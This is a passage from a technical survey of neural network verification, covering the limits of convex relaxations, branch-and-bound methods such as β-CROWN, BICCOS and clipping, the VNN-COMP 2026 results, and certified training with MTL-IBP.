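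With two inputs, relaxing neurons separately fails even for the maximum of two numbers. The natural network for it is

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

For inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network computing the same function always gets exact bounds from the triangle. Near some point on the line x1 = x2, every neuron in such a network is either stable or switches exactly on that line. There, a single ReLU plus a linear term can replace the whole network without loosening the triangle's bounds, and the bounds for that small network are inexact. Training therefore cannot remove the imprecision completely, although it can make it small on the inputs that matter.

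Joint relaxations can bound the maximum exactly, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that they have a barrier of their own. One of their constructions needs only one input, t, between −1 and 1. Its first layer computes u1 = ReLU(t + 1) and u2 = ReLU(t). As t increases, the point (u1, u2) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). Any convex region containing this bent path also contains (1, ½), the midpoint of its two ends, which the network never reaches. Now let the later layers compute

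|u1 − 1| + |u2 − ½|.

This is at least ½ everywhere on the path but 0 at the unreachable midpoint. Even a perfect convex enclosure of every layer therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0. If the last layer's weights were 1,000 times larger, the error would be at least 500.

Enclosing several layers at once does not solve the problem in general, because adding layers that copy their inputs can separate the two halves of the network. Mao and colleagues show that for any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, a relaxation spanning that fraction fails on some network. Enclosing the entire network as tightly as possible is no easier than the original verification problem. Their proofs, formalised in the proof-checking language Lean, also cover networks with sigmoids. A verifier that uses only convex relaxation therefore cannot be complete, but one that also divides the input set into enough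 pieces can be.

### Why looseness grows with depth and radius

Interval bounds loosen quickly with depth. If the example's first layer, which turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), is applied twice, it gives (2·x1, 2·x2). Ten applications multiply each input by 32, so the true range of each output is −32 to 32. The interval bounds, however, double in width at every layer and reach −1,024 to 1,024.

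CROWN would be exact on those ten layers, because they contain no ReLUs. Its errors come from unstable neurons and compound through the limits l and u. Suppose the example's output y feeds another neuron, ReLU(y − 2.5). Since y never exceeds 2, this neuron is always off. But a verifier with an upper bound of 3 on y has to treat the neuron as unstable, and its upper line then allows outputs up to 0.5. The error in one layer thus causes a new error in the next, which passes to later layers.

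Zhang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. For digit classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average radius that CROWN could prove fell from 0.026 with three layers to 0.010 with four. Part of the drop may be because the deeper network is itself less robust.

A larger perturbation radius makes more neurons unstable and widens the range of those that already are. For a neuron whose sum ranges from −r to r, the upper line is too high by up to r/2, and the triangle's area is r²/2. Doubling the range therefore doubles the worst error and quadruples the area.

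The effect on a robustness proof is easy to calculate for the sample (−1, 0), where the prediction stays "low" as long as y is at most 1. For a radius ε between 0.5 and 1, the upper bounds on y are:

- 2ε − 1 for the true maximum, so the prediction is robust up to ε = 1
- 4(2ε − 1)/3 for linear relaxation, which proves robustness up to ε = 0.875
- 2(2ε − 1) for intervals, which prove it up to ε = 0.75.

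### What "unknown" means

An incomplete verifier can return "unknown" whether the property is true or false. In the example, the prediction is robust at radius 0.9, but linear relaxation bounds y by 1.07, which is above the threshold of 1, so the answer is "unknown". At radius 1.1, the bound is 1.49 and the answer is again "unknown", but counterexamples exist.

Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-Globe* that one cannot tell from the bound alone how far it is from the true optimum. Verifiers therefore often also run an attack, which follows the network's gradients to search for a counterexample. If the attack finds none, the answer remains "unknown", because such searches can get stuck far from the worst input.

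If the verifier returns "unknown" when checking whether a feature is safe to free, the feature stays fixed. The formal explanation is still sufficient, but it may include features it does not need. Boumazouza and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the relaxation is so loose that the verifier cannot prove that any feature is safe to free.

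## Splitting a query until it can be decided

When bound propagation returns "unknown", a verifier can divide the query into cases and compute new bounds for each. The bounds are usually tighter because less can vary within a case. Branch and bound repeats this step on every undecided case until the verifier has proved them all or found a counterexample. Most complete verifiers work this way, and much of their recent progress has come from handling more cases per second or needing fewer cases.

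### Splitting on neurons

In the running example, y never exceeds 2 on the full square, so the property y ≤ 2.5 is true. Linear relaxation cannot prove it, because its upper bound is 3. Splitting on the two neurons, with sums z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, does prove it:

1. Suppose z1 ≤ 0. The first neuron outputs 0, so y is at most the second neuron's upper line, z2/2 + 1. Since z2 never exceeds 2, neither does y. This case is closed.
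2. Suppose z1 ≥ 0. The first neuron outputs exactly z1, so y ≤ z1 + z2/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. This still reaches 3 at (1, 1), so the verifier also splits on the second neuron.
3. If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, then y = z1, which is at most 2.
4. If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, then y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is also at most 2.

The proof has three leaves (cases that need no further splitting), although the two neurons have four on/off combinations. With hundreds of unstable neurons, a proof is feasible only if the search closes most branches near the top of the tree.

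Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each leaf. The bound there is exact if the verifier also uses the conditions that define the leaf, such as z1 ≥ 0.

### Splitting on inputs

The alternative is to cut the input set into smaller boxes. In the example, halving the range of x1 gives an upper bound of 1.33 for the left half and 2.67 for the right half. Halving the right half again gives upper bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, so this proof also has three leaves.

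Input splitting needs a gap between the true maximum and the threshold. With this relaxation, it could never prove y ≤ 2, however many boxes it used. The box that contains the corner (1, 1) always includes points where z2 is positive and points where it is negative, so the relaxation's upper bound is always above the true value of 2. Splitting on neurons proves y ≤ 2 with the same three leaves as before.

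The number of inputs matters even more, because halving every input once produces 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network and 2^3072 for a small colour image. PyRAT, for example, splits on inputs for smaller problems and on neurons for larger ReLU networks, according to its developers in the report by Kaulen and colleagues.

### How β-CROWN uses the split conditions

Ordinary bound propagation finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function over a whole box. It cannot use a condition like z1 ≥ 0, which cuts diagonally across the box. Earlier verifiers therefore passed each case to a linear-programming solver. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead multiplies each condition by a number β that is at least 0 and adds the result to the linear function.

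A lower bound on y shows the effect. In the leaf where both neurons are on, y = 2·x1, and the minimum over the square is −2. But x1 = −1 is impossible in this leaf, because z1 and z2 add up to 2·x1 and neither can be negative. Since subtracting nonnegative quantities can only lower the result,

y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·z1 − β2·z2.

With β1 = β2 = 1, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, so the lower bound rises from −2 to the true minimum, 0.

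For a whole network, the backward pass adds such a term at each neuron that the verifier has split. The verifier then extends α-CROWN's search over slopes to the multipliers and computes

max over α and β of ( min over x in X of L(x, α, β) ).

Every permitted choice of multipliers gives a sound bound, as with the slopes. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed limits on the hidden neurons, the best choice gives the same bound as the linear program.

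The multipliers can also be used to detect impossible cases. Around the sample (−1, 0) with radius 0.9, x1 is at most −0.1, so the two neurons cannot both be on. If both multipliers equal t, the upper bound on y for the case where both are on is −0.2(1 + t), which falls without limit as t grows. No input could satisfy such a bound, so the case is empty. Plain CROWN cannot detect this, so a search built on it needs a linear-programming solver to be complete.

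### Thousands of cases at once

All cases in a search share the same network weights and differ only in their split conditions, neuron limits, slopes and multipliers, so a GPU can run the backward pass for many of them in one batch. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the library behind α,β-CROWN can process up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass.

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on 100 queries about a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour per query. An older search using linear programming averaged 2,368 seconds and 1,021 branches, and ran out of time on 36% of the queries. β-CROWN, with the same rule for choosing neurons, averaged 226 seconds and 509,609 branches, and ran out of time on 6%. β-CROWN therefore processed about 2,250 branches per second, compared with 0.4 for the older search. The figures for the older search come from its developers, so different hardware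 may explain part of this roughly 5,000-fold difference, but it could hardly explain all of it.

### Clipping the input set

A split can also tighten the limits on other hidden neurons. At radius 0.9 around (−1, 0), linear relaxation bounds y by 1.07, just above the threshold of 1 for the prediction "low". If the verifier splits on the first neuron, the bound drops to 0.8 in the case z1 ≤ 0. In the case z1 ≥ 0, the bound is still 1.07 if the limits on z2 stay the same, and the verifier has to split again.

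But the second split is unnecessary. Since x1 is at most −0.1, the condition x1 + x2 ≥ 0 means x2 must be at least 0.1. Then z2 is at most −0.2, so the second neuron is off and y = z1 ≤ 0.8.

β-CROWN can in principle tighten hidden limits in this way, but doing it for every neuron in every case takes too long. Implementations therefore usually keep the limits from the start of the search. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, developed two faster methods:

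- Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every point satisfying a condition, then recomputes all the neuron limits from linear formulas that the verifier has already stored. In the example, x2 now starts at 0.1 instead of −0.9.
- Complete clipping bounds selected neurons directly under the conditions, without first rounding the remaining region out to a box. With a single condition, the problem has one unknown multiplier, and sorting its n possible turning points gives the exact answer. With several conditions, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time.

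In one comparison, complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, while the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds. The two were about equally accurate.

Clipping also helps when the verifier splits on inputs. In the proof of y ≤ 2.5, the backward pass gives y ≤ x1 + 2. This proves the property wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, so only the strip with x1 from 0.5 to 1 remains. Recomputing the bounds on that strip gives y ≤ 2.4, which completes the proof without any splits.

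The table shows the effect on three benchmarks with input splitting. Times are totals over the properties that the verifier proved.

| Benchmark | Cases, no clipping | Cases, complete clipping | Time, no clipping | Time, relaxed clipping | Time, complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stability | 142 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 99 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 151 s | 169 s |
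| Networks in computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

On the first benchmark, the number of cases fell by 96% but the time fell by only 27%, because each remaining case takes longer. On the last, complete clipping halved the number of cases but nearly doubled the time. The number of properties proved rose by one on ACAS Xu and did not change on the other two benchmarks.

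Clipping helps more on harder queries. For one stability property of a drone controller, α,β-CROWN timed out after three days without clipping. It took 58 hours with relaxed clipping, and 22 hours and 1.1 billion cases with complete clipping.

### Reusing closed cases

In ordinary branch and bound, closing one case does nothing for the others. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, introduced BICCOS, which turns each closed case into a constraint that holds throughout the search. Such a constraint is called a cutting plane, or cut. Give each neuron an indicator s that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If the verifier has proved the property for the case where a set P of neurons is on and a set N is off, any counterexample must satisfy

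(sum of s over P) − (sum of s over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P.

For the sample at radius 0.9, closing the case where both neurons are on gives the cut s1 + s2 ≤ 1. The relaxation lets the indicators s1 and s2 take any value between 0 and 1, and each neuron's output is at most 0.8 times its indicator. With the cut, y ≤ 0.8(s1 + s2) ≤ 0.8, which settles the query without any split.

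Such a cut rarely helps in the tree that produced it. If that tree split on the first neuron at the top, then s1 = 0 throughout the other branch, so the cut already holds there. BICCOS therefore drops the conditions that seem to contribute least to a closed case and checks whether the proof still works without them, because a cut with fewer neurons excludes more combinations. It also grows several shallow trees before the main search, each with different splits, and shares the cuts among them.

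An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, took its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, which may find none in time on large networks. On two image benchmarks with networks of 14 to 32 million parameters, BICCOS proved 125 and 140 properties, compared with 119 and 134 for GCP-CROWN and 119 and 135 for β-CROWN. On a smaller classifier, BICCOS reached a certified accuracy of 54.5%, compared with 47.5% for β-CROWN. Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 65% on that classifier. In later tests by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, adding clipping to BICCOS raised the totals on the two large-network benchmarks from 121 to 131 and from 138 to 144.

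NeuralSAT reuses closed cases through conflict-driven clause learning, as SAT solvers do. In the example, it would record the clause "the first neuron is off or the second is off". Once the search turns the first neuron on, the clause forces the second off without any bound computation. BICCOS instead puts the same fact into the bound computation, where it can tighten a bound before the search has fixed either neuron.

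On the ACAS Xu benchmark in the table above, NeuralSAT proved 138 properties, the same number as α,β-CROWN without clipping. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the clauses, because the tools differ in many other ways. According to its developers, NeuralSAT needs no tuning for individual benchmarks.

### Which neuron to split

The order of splits can determine whether a search finishes. Computing the bounds for a split on every unstable neuron would take too long, so verifiers use estimates. A common rule, BaBSR, scores each neuron by quickly approximating how much splitting it would improve the bound. Another, filtered smart branching (FSB), takes the best candidates from that ranking, computes bounds after a trial split of each, and chooses the one with the largest improvement. In tests by Wang and colleagues, replacing BaBSR with FSB cut β-CROWN's average time from 226 to 118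 seconds.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extend the simulation to two successive splits, but only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice affects the most cases. One of their scores counts the neurons that become stable in each branch. If a split stabilises a neurons in one branch and b in the other, its score is

ab / (a + b + 1).

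A split that stabilises five neurons on each side scores 2.3, while one that stabilises nine on one side and one on the other scores 0.8. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because a search has to finish both branches.

The largest reported gain, 57% more solved queries, comes from a single benchmark, on which the verifier Marabou solved 47 of 235 queries instead of 30. Under different settings, the total varied between 36 and 47 without a steady trend, so part of the gain may be due to tuning. On four sets of digit classifiers, the change ranged from one query fewer to nine more, out of 500. In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, lookahead solved one more query on each of two benchmarks and no more on the other four, but it shortened the searches that ended in a proof by 15% to 24% on average.

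### Finding counterexamples sooner

The order in which a verifier visits branches matters little when the property is true, because it has to close every branch, but it can shorten the search when the property is false, because one counterexample is enough. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, a verifier that first visits the branches most likely to contain a counterexample. Oliva estimates this likelihood from how far the relaxed bound violates the property and how many neurons the search has already split. After more splits, less relaxation remains, so an apparent violation is more likely to be real.

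One version of Oliva always takes the most promising case. Another sometimes chooses less promising ones, mostly early on, to avoid getting stuck in the wrong part of the tree. Across 690 queries about small image classifiers, Oliva's largest speedup over existing methods on a single query was 25 times for handwritten digits and 80 times for colour images. The gains were greatest for false properties.

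Marabou 2.0, a successor to Reluplex, searches for counterexamples with a procedure called DeepSoI. DeepSoI lets a candidate solution violate the ReLU relations, adds up the violations, and tries to reduce the total. If the total reaches zero, the candidate matches a real run of the network and is a counterexample. Marabou can also split on the neuron that it estimates affects this total most. In tests by Davis and colleagues, Marabou solved 405 of 500 queries with this rule on one set of digit classifiers, compared with 370 with the BaBSR rule. On another set, it solved only 130, compared with 183 with BaBSR.

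E-Globe, by Li and colleagues, combines β-CROWN's bounds with a stronger attack. Like the mixed-integer encoding, it writes each unstable neuron's sum as a difference h − n of two nonnegative parts, but it replaces the on/off switch with the condition h × n = 0. This lets a solver for smooth nonlinear problems search for the worst input directly. The solver may stop at a local optimum, but every solution it returns matches a real run of the network to within a tiny numerical tolerance.

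In tests on 100 colour images, the usual gradient attack gave a usable estimate of the worst output for 42% of them at radius 0.03 and 21% at radius 0.01. E-Globe's solver gave one for every image, usually very close to the true optimum. The solver took up to 30 seconds when there were fewer than about 180 unstable neurons, while the gradient attack took 0.002 seconds.

E-Globe also uses the on/off pattern of the worst input found so far to choose the next split. Li and colleagues tested this rule on a single query. Their method is formally incomplete because it stops once the gap between its two bounds is small enough, which can leave a property undecided when its true margin is close to zero.

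### Splitting functions other than ReLU

Splitting the input range of a sigmoid or sine makes each piece of the function easier to enclose than the whole, even though the pieces are still curved. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenBaB, which can split any nonlinear function, including functions of two inputs such as multiplication, at any point.

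GenBaB splits the range between the limits l and u at the point p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines from l to p and from p to u, because the midpoint is often a poor place to split. It computes these points in advance for a grid of possible limits and stores them in a table, which takes between one and 13 minutes per model to build. Its own rule for choosing neurons estimates the effect of a split on the final bound by using linear formulas saved from the first backward pass.

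Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on images that plain CROWN could not prove robust and for which an attack found no adversarial example. For a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, α,β-CROWN proved 4 of 100 images robust without branch and bound, and 60 with GenBaB. Splitting at midpoints with a version of BaBSR proved 9. GenBaB's rule for choosing neurons raised this to 56, and its table of split points raised it to 60.

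The gains depend on the type of network. On a recurrent network for handwritten digits, GenBaB proved 84 images instead of 82. On one small vision transformer, it proved 72 instead of 3, out of at most 92 possible. Splitting only the transformer's ReLUs was enough to prove 70. On a benchmark about planning power plant output, GenBaB proved all 22 properties that had no known counterexample, compared with 16 without branch and bound.

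### When the GPU runs out of memory

A faster search does not help if the verifier cannot fit the network and its bounds into GPU memory. The backward pass needs the weight matrices and the coefficients of the linear functions, and standard implementations keep them all on a single GPU. Dividing the cases among several GPUs can speed up the search, but each GPU must still hold the full network.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models and tested both on two GPUs. One of them, tensor parallelism, divides the matrices and the work on them between the GPUs. For a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. But to avoid communication at every step, their version uses interval bounds for some hidden neurons, which makes the final bounds much looser in deeper networks.

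The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix, assembles the full matrix just before using it, and then discards the other half. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds were identical to those from a single GPU. On networks with 4,096 or 8,192 neurons per layer, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%, less than with tensor parallelism, because each GPU still holds all the coefficients.

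In branch and bound, the α values take up most of the memory, so neither figure applies. The verifier stores a separate set of these slopes for every case in the batch. For a digit classifier, a batch size of 4,096 used about 1.5 GB, of which the 1.5 MB of weights made up less than 0.1%. Dividing the weights between two GPUs slightly increased memory use, because assembling them takes extra space. Memory use also rose for a larger image classifier with 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of α values.

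Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose dividing the α values among GPUs as the next step. Until then, the simplest way to save memory is to use a smaller batch. Reducing the batch size from 4,096 to 512 cut the digit classifier's peak memory from 1,537 MB to 212 MB, but the GPU then processed only about an eighth as many cases in each round.

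## What neural network verifiers can solve in 2026

Most of the evidence about what verifiers can do comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. In July 2026, 13 tools competed on 30 benchmarks containing 3,618 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the queries in the main track. Nearly all the queries it did not settle concerned networks that process images.

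### How the competition works

Teams submit their programs and settings, and the organisers run them on cloud machines of equal cost. Each machine has either 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, or fewer cores and a GPU with 16 or 24 GB of memory.

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each query. The rules cap the total at six hours per benchmark, although two benchmarks in 2026 had totals of 11.5 and 15 hours. The average limit in the main track was 141 seconds, so a tool that typically needs an hour per query scores poorly even if it would eventually get the right answer.

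A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout or "unknown". The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 queries the same weight as one with 1,080. Until 2025, faster answers also earned a bonus, but now any correct answer within the time limit earns the same, as Kaulen and colleagues explain.

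The competing teams vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the teams form the regular track, and those with fewer votes, but at least one, form the extended track. *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) summarises the fifth competition, from which the two tracks date. In 2026 there were 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones.

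### The 2026 results

The regular track had 3,373 queries. The table gives the results Ladner and colleagues report for seven of the tools. The highest possible score was 2,400.

| Tool | Queries settled | Proofs | Counterexamples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1,813.6 |
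| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,149.5 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 1,000.5 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 665.3 |

Almost a third of these queries come from one benchmark, safeNLP, which consists of two classifiers with 128 hidden neurons each. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier must then prove or disprove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box that contains the numbers for many rewordings of one sentence. A proof therefore covers the small classifier but not the language model. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries, and 662 of the properties were false. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's share falls only to 91%, but SuperSimple's falls from 46%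 to 32%.

NeuralSAT lost third place to PyRAT because of the penalty for wrong answers. It got no points on the safeNLP benchmark, where 86 of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. If it had answered "unknown" in those cases, it would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

α,β-CROWN settled every query in 13 of the 24 benchmarks and all but one in four others. These 17 benchmarks include networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, look up records in databases and detect malware. They also include networks that propose settings for a power grid. The property there is that the proposed settings never break the grid's physical constraints by more than a tolerance, and α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 queries.

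In 2017, Reluplex spent about 110 hours on one ACAS Xu property. PyRAT has since proved that property for all 45 networks in less than three seconds each, not counting start-up time.

The seven remaining benchmarks all concern images, and they account for 205 of the 209 queries that α,β-CROWN failed to settle:

- 77 about vision transformers
- 40 about CIFAR-100 classifiers
- 28 about small image classifiers with a limit of 30 seconds per query
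- 23 about a TinyImageNet classifier
- 22 about networks trained to be provably robust
- 9 about traffic-sign classifiers
- 6 about a simplified version of the object detector YOLO.

The traffic-sign benchmark is the only one of the seven where no tool proved any property. Most of its networks' weights are restricted to −1 or 1 so that the networks can run on small devices. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, so there may have been little to prove at the benchmark's radii.

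### CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and VGG-16

Three benchmarks test robustness on fairly large image classifiers. The CIFAR-100 benchmark has two networks that sort colour images of 32 × 32 pixels into 100 classes. They have 17 and 19 convolutional layers, and the larger one is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard design. The TinyImageNet benchmark has one network, with 17 convolutional layers, that distinguishes 200 classes. These three networks have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, and the time limit is 100 seconds per image. The third benchmark uses the much larger VGG-16 and has only 18 queries, so the limit averages 20 minutes per query.

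In each cell of the table, the first number is the number of proofs and the second is the number of counterexamples. A dash means the tool produced neither or did not take part.

| Tool | CIFAR-100 (200 queries) | TinyImageNet (200) | VGG-16 (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 + 33 | 139 + 38 | 18 + 0 |
| Vibecheck | 125 + 33 | 139 + 39 | 16 + 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 104 + 33 | 100 + 36 | 15 + 0 |
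| Bright | 89 + 33 | 104 + 36 | – |
| PyRAT | 88 + 31 | 75 + 35 | 15 + 0 |
| NNV | 93 + 12 | 80 + 10 | – |
| SuperSimple | 0 + 33 | 0 + 35 | – |

On the first two benchmarks, most of the tools found nearly the same number of counterexamples, but the number of proofs varied widely. The two best tools proved 139 properties of the TinyImageNet network, while PyRAT proved 75.

The CIFAR-100 networks were trained using CROWN's bounds, which tends to make those bounds tighter. A ResNet-18 trained only for accuracy would probably be much harder to verify, so these results don't show that verifiers can handle every classifier of this size.

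### A baseline without branch and bound

SuperSimple is a minimal verifier that Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a teaching tool and a baseline for the competition. It searches for a counterexample with a gradient attack, then tries to prove the property with CROWN, then with α-CROWN. If all three fail, it returns "unknown". It ran on a machine without a GPU.

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Branch and bound, cutting planes and GPUs therefore seem to matter mainly for proofs, while a basic attack finds most of the counterexamples that any tool can find. One exception is SoundnessBench, a benchmark with counterexamples designed to be hidden from gradient attacks. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and SuperSimple found none.

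Kaulen also intended the baseline to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. On the malware benchmark, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 queries, more than PyRAT or Vibecheck. On the small image classifiers with the 30-second limit, it settled 147 queries, compared with 152 for the winner. Neither benchmark now does much to separate good verifiers from basic ones.

### Vibecheck

Vibecheck came second in its first competition, although an AI system wrote it in two months. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", or having an AI write a program from instructions in ordinary language.

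Vibecheck uses bound propagation with adjustable slopes, zonotopes, star sets and a mixed-integer solver, all methods that earlier verifiers introduced. It also has a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs, which Wehbe and Bak describe as "maybe new". Vibecheck settled 56 fewer queries than α,β-CROWN overall, and most of the gap came from queries about traffic signs, vision transformers and the networks for computer systems. It settled one more query than α,β-CROWN on TinyImageNet. The organisers found one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck.

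The same group also entered nnenum, a verifier that predates AI coding agents. It settled 1,378 queries and came 11th. This comparison somewhat overstates Vibecheck's advantage, because nnenum ran without a GPU and on only about half of the benchmarks.

Vibecheck's success depended on Bak's expertise and earlier public work as well as the coding agent. Bak is one of VNN-COMP's two general chairs, according to the competition's website. The leading methods were already published, and α,β-CROWN's code is public. The benchmarks and results of earlier competitions are also public, and they provide thousands of queries for testing a new verifier. Vibecheck is good evidence that experts can now build a competitive verifier quickly, but not that someone without their knowledge could do the same.

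### Changes since 2023

The competition has grown quickly, but its networks have not become larger. In 2025, seven tools finished, and the competition had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. All seven tools returned in 2026, along with six new ones. No network with a published size in the 2026 benchmarks is larger than VGG-16, which has been in the competition since 2022. More than half of the 30 benchmarks have names dated between 2022 and 2024. The current CIFAR-100 benchmark keeps only two of the four networks it had in 2022.

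The range of properties that verifiers can check has grown more than the range of network sizes they can handle. VNN-LIB, the format the competition uses for its queries, could previously describe only a single run of a single network. Version 2.0, released in 2026, also allows properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same one, such as monotonicity, which compares a network's outputs for two inputs. A new benchmark in the extended track tests ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, and all 50 of its properties turned out to be false. α,β-CROWN settled all 245 queries in the extended track, but only four tools settled any in the "isomorphic ACAS Xu" benchmark, and only two settled any in a benchmark with a multimodal network.

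α,β-CROWN ranked first every year from 2021 to 2025, as Zhou and colleagues point out, and again in 2026. Changes lower in the ranking are harder to interpret. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth, although the official summaries list the same version of its code for both years. It faced new competitors and different benchmarks, and if the listing is correct, the tool itself did not get worse.

### Limits of the scores

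Competing teams proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, including seven from the α,β-CROWN team. α,β-CROWN had the top score or tied for it on all 17 benchmarks that others proposed, so these proposals did not decide first place. It lost points only on its own seven, where Vibecheck scored slightly higher.

The choice of benchmarks does affect the gap between α,β-CROWN and the other tools. PyRAT earned 84% of the available points on the 17 benchmarks from other proposers, but only 54% on the seven from the α,β-CROWN team. Those seven include the vision transformers and the drone controller, which the team developed in its own verification research. Tools that specialise in other kinds of problem are therefore at a disadvantage.

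The share of queries that verifiers settle also depends on how the proposers chose them. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust, which helps explain why SuperSimple proved nothing there. For the power-grid networks, they adjusted the perturbations and thresholds until a simple attack no longer found counterexamples easily. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 127 of the 200 filtered CIFAR-100 images (63.5%), but its certified accuracy on an unfiltered sample could be higher or lower.

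Tuning is another difficulty, because teams can choose different settings for every benchmark, and some choose different algorithms. NNV's developers, for example, use the size of the network and its input to decide whether to start with an exact method or an approximate one. Someone with a new network has to find good settings themselves and may get worse results. NeuralSAT uses the same settings on every benchmark, so the 78% of regular queries it settled may be a better guide to what a new user can expect.

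The scores cannot measure progress from one year to the next either. Many benchmarks generate their queries from a new random seed each year, which prevents teams from preparing for particular queries. Time limits, benchmarks and the division into tracks also change. Every score is relative to the best tool of that year, so a verifier could improve considerably and still score lower than before. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress over the years.

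## Networks trained to be provable, and probabilistic guarantees

Most networks are hard to verify partly because their training did not favour weights that make their outputs easy to bound. Certified training adds worst-case bounds to the training loss, so the network learns weights that keep those bounds tight. This is not enough for the largest image classifiers, and researchers therefore prove different kinds of claims about them. These claims may use another measure of distance, apply to a randomised version of the classifier, or cover most inputs in a region rather than all.

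### Training against a bound

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network gives higher scores to wrong classes. For a robust network, the loss should be low even at the worst input near each training image. Finding that input exactly is as hard as verification, but two estimates of the loss there are easy to compute. The adversarial loss is the loss at an input found by a gradient attack, so it never exceeds the worst-case loss. Guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs give the verified loss, which is never below the worst-case loss.

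Adversarial training uses only the first. The resulting networks withstand known attacks but remain hard to verify. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, illustrate the difference between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. One network kept 57.7% accuracy under attack at radius 4/255, while the best certified accuracy at the time was 9.5%, at a quarter of that radius and on images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

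The running example shows what training on a bound does. At radius 0.9 around (−1, 0), y never exceeds 0.8, but the interval bound is 1.6, above the threshold of 1 for "low". Now let training adjust a weight w on the second input:

y = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) + ReLU(x1 − w·x2).

The interval bound becomes 2(0.9w − 0.1). Lowering w from 1 to 2/3 reduces this bound to 1, so intervals alone are then enough to prove that the prediction is robust. But the change also lowers the output at (0.1, 1) from 1.1 to 0.77, which turns "high" into "low". If "high" was correct there, the network is now less accurate.

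### The MTL-IBP loss

De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP combines the two losses:

L = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_ver,

where L_adv is the adversarial loss, L_ver is the verified loss from interval bounds, and α is between 0 and 1. (This α has nothing to do with the slopes in α-CROWN.) Take the original example network at radius 0.9, with the loss ln(1 + e^(y − 1)). The adversarial loss is 0.60 at the worst real input, the verified loss is 1.04, and α = 0.5 gives 0.82.

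Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives pure interval training. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the best compromise was an α between 0.001 and 0.01 at radius 2/255, and about 0.5 at radius 8/255. Branch and bound is less effective at the larger radius, so the network has to be easier to bound.

The combined loss can be lower than the true worst case, but this does not make proofs unsound, because a verifier checks the network after training. The same applies to SABR, an alternative method that computes interval bounds only on a small box around the adversarial input.

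### Why loose bounds can train better

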